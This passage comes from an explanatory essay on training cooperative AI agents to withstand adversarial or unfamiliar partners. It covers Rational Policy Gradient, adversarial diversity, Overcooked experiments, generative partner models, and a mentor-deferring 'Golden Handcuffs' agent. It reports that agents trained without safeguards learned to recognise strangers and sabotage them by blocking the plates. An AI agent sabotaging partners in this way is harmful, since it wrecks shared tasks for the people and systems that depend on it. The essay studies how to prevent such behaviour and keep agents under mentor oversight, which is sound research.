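$$\max_{\pi_i} O_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_i\in \mathrm{BR}(\pi'_{-i})\ \text{for some}\ \pi'_{-i},$$

where BR stands for the best responses to the other players' policies. Frightening the animals is never a best response, since a partner does better by hunting stag with a stag hunter and hare with a hare hunter. The rule therefore excludes it.

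But the rule doesn't exclude a partner who hunts hare, because that is the best response to another hare hunter. The adversary can still leave a stag-hunting agent with nothing, so the agent learns to hunt hare. Lauffer and colleagues report the same result for Chicken, where adversarial training produces the cautious action with or without the rule. Their rule excludes partners who act out of spite but not those who act out of fear. Optimin excludes both in the stag hunt because it considers whether a betrayal benefits the partner against the agent's agreed strategy, not against someone else's.

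The rule is more useful when partners can succeed in several ways but must choose the same one. In one small cooperative game, ordinary adversarial training leaves the agent with a score of −1 whatever it does. With the rule, the agent learns to choose between two actions with equal probability, which guarantees an average score of 0.5 with any rational partner.

### How Rational Policy Gradient works

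It is hard to check directly whether a neural network's policy is a best response to anyone. Lauffer and colleagues avoid the check by giving each simulated partner a training companion called a manipulator. The partner only ever learns to earn more for itself, mostly by playing with its manipulator. The manipulator pursues the adversarial goal, and it can do so only by changing what the partner learns. Each update has four steps:

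1. Copy every partner, and let each copy take one or more learning steps towards a higher reward with its manipulator.
2. Let the copies play with each other in the original game, and measure how well they meet the adversarial goal.
3. Adjust each manipulator in the direction that would have made the copies meet that goal better after learning.
4. Let the real partners take one ordinary learning step with the adjusted manipulators.

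After training, the developers discard the manipulators. The partners also play a little with each other during training. Otherwise a manipulator could meet its goal by keeping its partner so inexperienced that the partner fails with anyone else.

Lauffer and colleagues apply this to several earlier methods. One of them, adversarial diversity, tries to find different ways of doing the same task by training teams that score well when teammates play together (self-play) but badly when teams swap members (cross-play). A small game shows how this can lead to sabotage. Both players receive the payoff in the cell.

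| | Column plays C | Column plays D | Column plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Row plays B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The teams (A, C) and (B, E) represent two different solutions. Each team scores 1, and mixed teams score 0. If the first team's column player switches from C to D, its own team's score drops by only 0.1, but its score with the other team's row player falls from 0 to −1. Ordinary adversarial diversity leads to this switch because it rewards low scores between teams. The new rule excludes D because D is worse than C whatever the row player does.

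In the cooking game Overcooked, two cooks prepare and serve soup together. The table shows the rewards in a small kitchen called Cramped Room. CoMeDi is an earlier attempt to prevent sabotage.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial diversity with the rule | 240 | 240 |

Strangers worked together perfectly with the rule, but without it the cooks recognised a stranger and stood in front of the plates so that nobody could finish a dish. The kitchen evidently allows few incompatible strategies, so sabotage accounted for almost all of the difference between 240 and 1.25.

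The rule also helped agents work with partners from separate training runs. In Cramped Room and another kitchen, agents trained with the rule did nearly perfectly with any partner. In two harder kitchens, they fell short of perfect scores but did much better than agents that had practised only with themselves.

The method can also find real weaknesses. One agent scored 240 with a copy of itself, but only 4.6 with an adversary that obeyed the rule. The agent expected both cooks to walk around each other clockwise, and the adversary walked counterclockwise. An agent could learn from this failure, because walking counterclockwise is a sensible thing for a partner to do.

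How well the rule protects an agent depends on the training method it is added to. Lauffer and colleagues tested several agents in a coin-collecting game, where the maximum score is about 1, against adversaries chosen to exploit their mistakes. An agent trained by adversarial diversity with the rule scored 0.25, not much better than the 0.16 of an agent trained only with itself. An agent trained directly against rational adversaries scored 0.72. Training is also slower, and adversarial diversity with the rule is about six times slower than self-play. Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that the partners will end up rational.

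### Learning from examples of cooperation

In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) define an acceptable partner by example. They train a generative model on records of simulated agents cooperating in Overcooked. The model turns a list of numbers into a partner's behaviour, and different numbers give different styles of play. The researchers then freeze the model and let an adversary choose the numbers, so the adversary can pick an awkward style but can't train the model to sabotage.

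Freezing the model isn't quite enough. An adversary that minimised the agent's score kept returning to the worst partners the model could produce, such as one that stood still in a corner. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore reward the adversary for maximising

$$V(\pi_P,\pi_P)-V(\pi_P,\pi_C),$$

which is the partner $\pi_P$'s score with a copy of itself minus its score with the agent $\pi_C$. A partner who stands in a corner scores nothing with anyone, so it earns the adversary nothing. The best choice is a partner who does well with its own kind and badly with the agent.

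Chaudhary and colleagues use this only in games with a shared reward, but the same idea softens pessimism in the stag hunt. Here the agent's loss is how far its payoff falls below what two copies of its partner would each get. The loss is 3 if the agent hunts stag and its partner hunts hare, and 1.5 if the agent hunts hare and its partner hunts stag. An agent that minimises its largest loss hunts stag a third of the time, while a maximin agent never does.

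Chaudhary and colleagues recruited forty people online, who each played six rounds with different AI partners. Their new method did about as well as the best earlier one in one kitchen, and 38% better in a more complicated kitchen where cooks could make two kinds of soup. This is better evidence about human partners than Lauffer and colleagues provide, because they tested their agents only with other AI agents. But the method Chaudhary and colleagues use needs records of good cooperation, and it can't prepare an agent for a sensible partner whose style is far from anything in those records.

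Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, offer a less demanding defence against sabotage. They take situations that arose while a team's members were playing with strangers, and train the team to do well from there. A cook who blocked the plates with a stranger must then play on with its own team while the plates are blocked. They simulate these situations with a learned model of the game, which greatly reduces the practice needed. However, the defence only works in games with several steps. In the small game with D and E, the players choose at the start, so there is no earlier situation to train from.

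### Partners who are irrational or malicious

All of these rules except maximin can fail if a partner does something the rule left out. Ismail proves that optimin becomes ordinary maximin if players stop assuming that others avoid harming themselves. The self-driving car example shows why that assumption is dangerous. If the car keeps its speed, the family would be badly hurt by crossing, so crossing is not a profitable deviation. Keeping its speed and expecting the family to wait is therefore an optimin point, and its worst case for the car includes no collision, even though a child might run into the road without calculating payoffs.

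Malice is easier to include if the agent knows about it. Suppose that seeing the agent get nothing is worth 2 to its partner. Hunting hare alone is then worth 5 to the partner, more than the 4.5 from a shared stag, so optimin counts the betrayal and values hunting stag at 0. But this requires the agent to know its partner's real payoffs, which a malicious partner has good reason to hide.

Sam Ganzfried's safe equilibrium, which Lanzetti and colleagues discuss, assumes that a partner is rational with a given probability and hostile otherwise. If a rational partner would hunt the stag, hunting it is worthwhile for the agent as long as the chance of a hostile partner is at most one third. This rule and the limited-departure rule protect the agent against partners who act irrationally, but a designer has to decide how much protection is enough.

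How pessimistic an agent should be about its partners depends on what it can do about the danger. When Lauffer and colleagues tested agents in the coin game against an adversary not bound by the rationality rule, every agent scored zero because the adversary refused to collect any coins. Training against such a partner would be useless. But a driver can slow down for a careless pedestrian, and an agent that never met one in training may not learn to do so. Developers could train an agent with rational partners to teach it cooperation and test it separately with irrational ones, assuming the worst case only for harm the agent can prevent.

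### Agents that defer to a mentor

Agents that hand unfamiliar choices to a mentor don't normally separate the world from their partners. Their models predict what the agent will observe and earn after an action. Those results depend partly on other agents, so a model in which a new partner cheats is just another model of the world. Ebtekar and Cohen do not discuss partners, so what follows is an inference from their theorems about the Golden Handcuffs agent.

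Let $E$ be the event that the agent makes a deal with someone it has never dealt with before. If the agent brings about the $n$th such deal by its own choice, and not under a mentor's control, the theorem requires that

$$n\,\big(\log_2(n+1)\big)^2 > L\cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}.$$

As before, $L$ is the imagined penalty, $K(E)$ is the event's description length in bits, and $C$ is a constant. Suppose the right side is 100. The left side is 99.3 when $n$ is 9 and 119.7 when $n$ is 10, so the mentors have to make the first nine deals. If the designers make $L$ ten times larger, the mentors have to make the first 36. Once the mentors have made that many, the theorem no longer rules out the agent making such a deal, but the agent may still decide not to.

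The mentors don't have to introduce every partner separately, because first deals with nine different people count as nine occurrences of the same event. But a partner who differs from the earlier ones in some simple way starts a new count. If the first nine partners were people and the next is a machine, "a first deal with a machine" is a new event. If that event takes three more bits to describe, the right side becomes 12.5, and the mentors have to make the first three deals with machines.

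The theorem applies to aggression in the same way. Let $E$ be the event that the agent attacks someone. If this takes as many bits to describe as a first deal, the agent can't attack by its own choice before the tenth attack either. Designers can't choose an $L$ that forbids the attack and allows the deal, because the formula doesn't depend on whether an event is good or bad. The difference has to come from the mentors. If they make deals with strangers and never attack anyone, they gradually lift the restriction on deals and leave the restriction on attacks in place.

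This separates the agent from the maximin player in Schelling's game, who strikes first however small the risk of being attacked. Both are pessimistic, but the maximin player falls back on defending itself, while the Golden Handcuffs agent falls back on handing control to a mentor. The agent also hands over control after a partner's first betrayal, provided that a short program can recognise the betrayal and $L$ is large enough. The mentor then decides whether to retaliate, forgive or ask for an explanation.

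The agent therefore tends to treat others as its mentors have. It can't be the first to break an agreement they have always kept. If they have always refused to deal with strangers, it will refuse too, and so it won't learn from its own experience whether the strangers could have been trusted.

The protection against aggression is also incomplete. An attack may be easy to describe, but a precaution that a rival would see as a threat probably isn't, because recognising one requires a model of the rival. If mentors have often bought defensive equipment, the agent may buy more of it without doing anything that a short program would classify as new. Handing control to a mentor also takes time. The mentor can decide how to respond to a broken contract, but may be too slow when the agent, like Schelling's householder, is facing someone with a gun.
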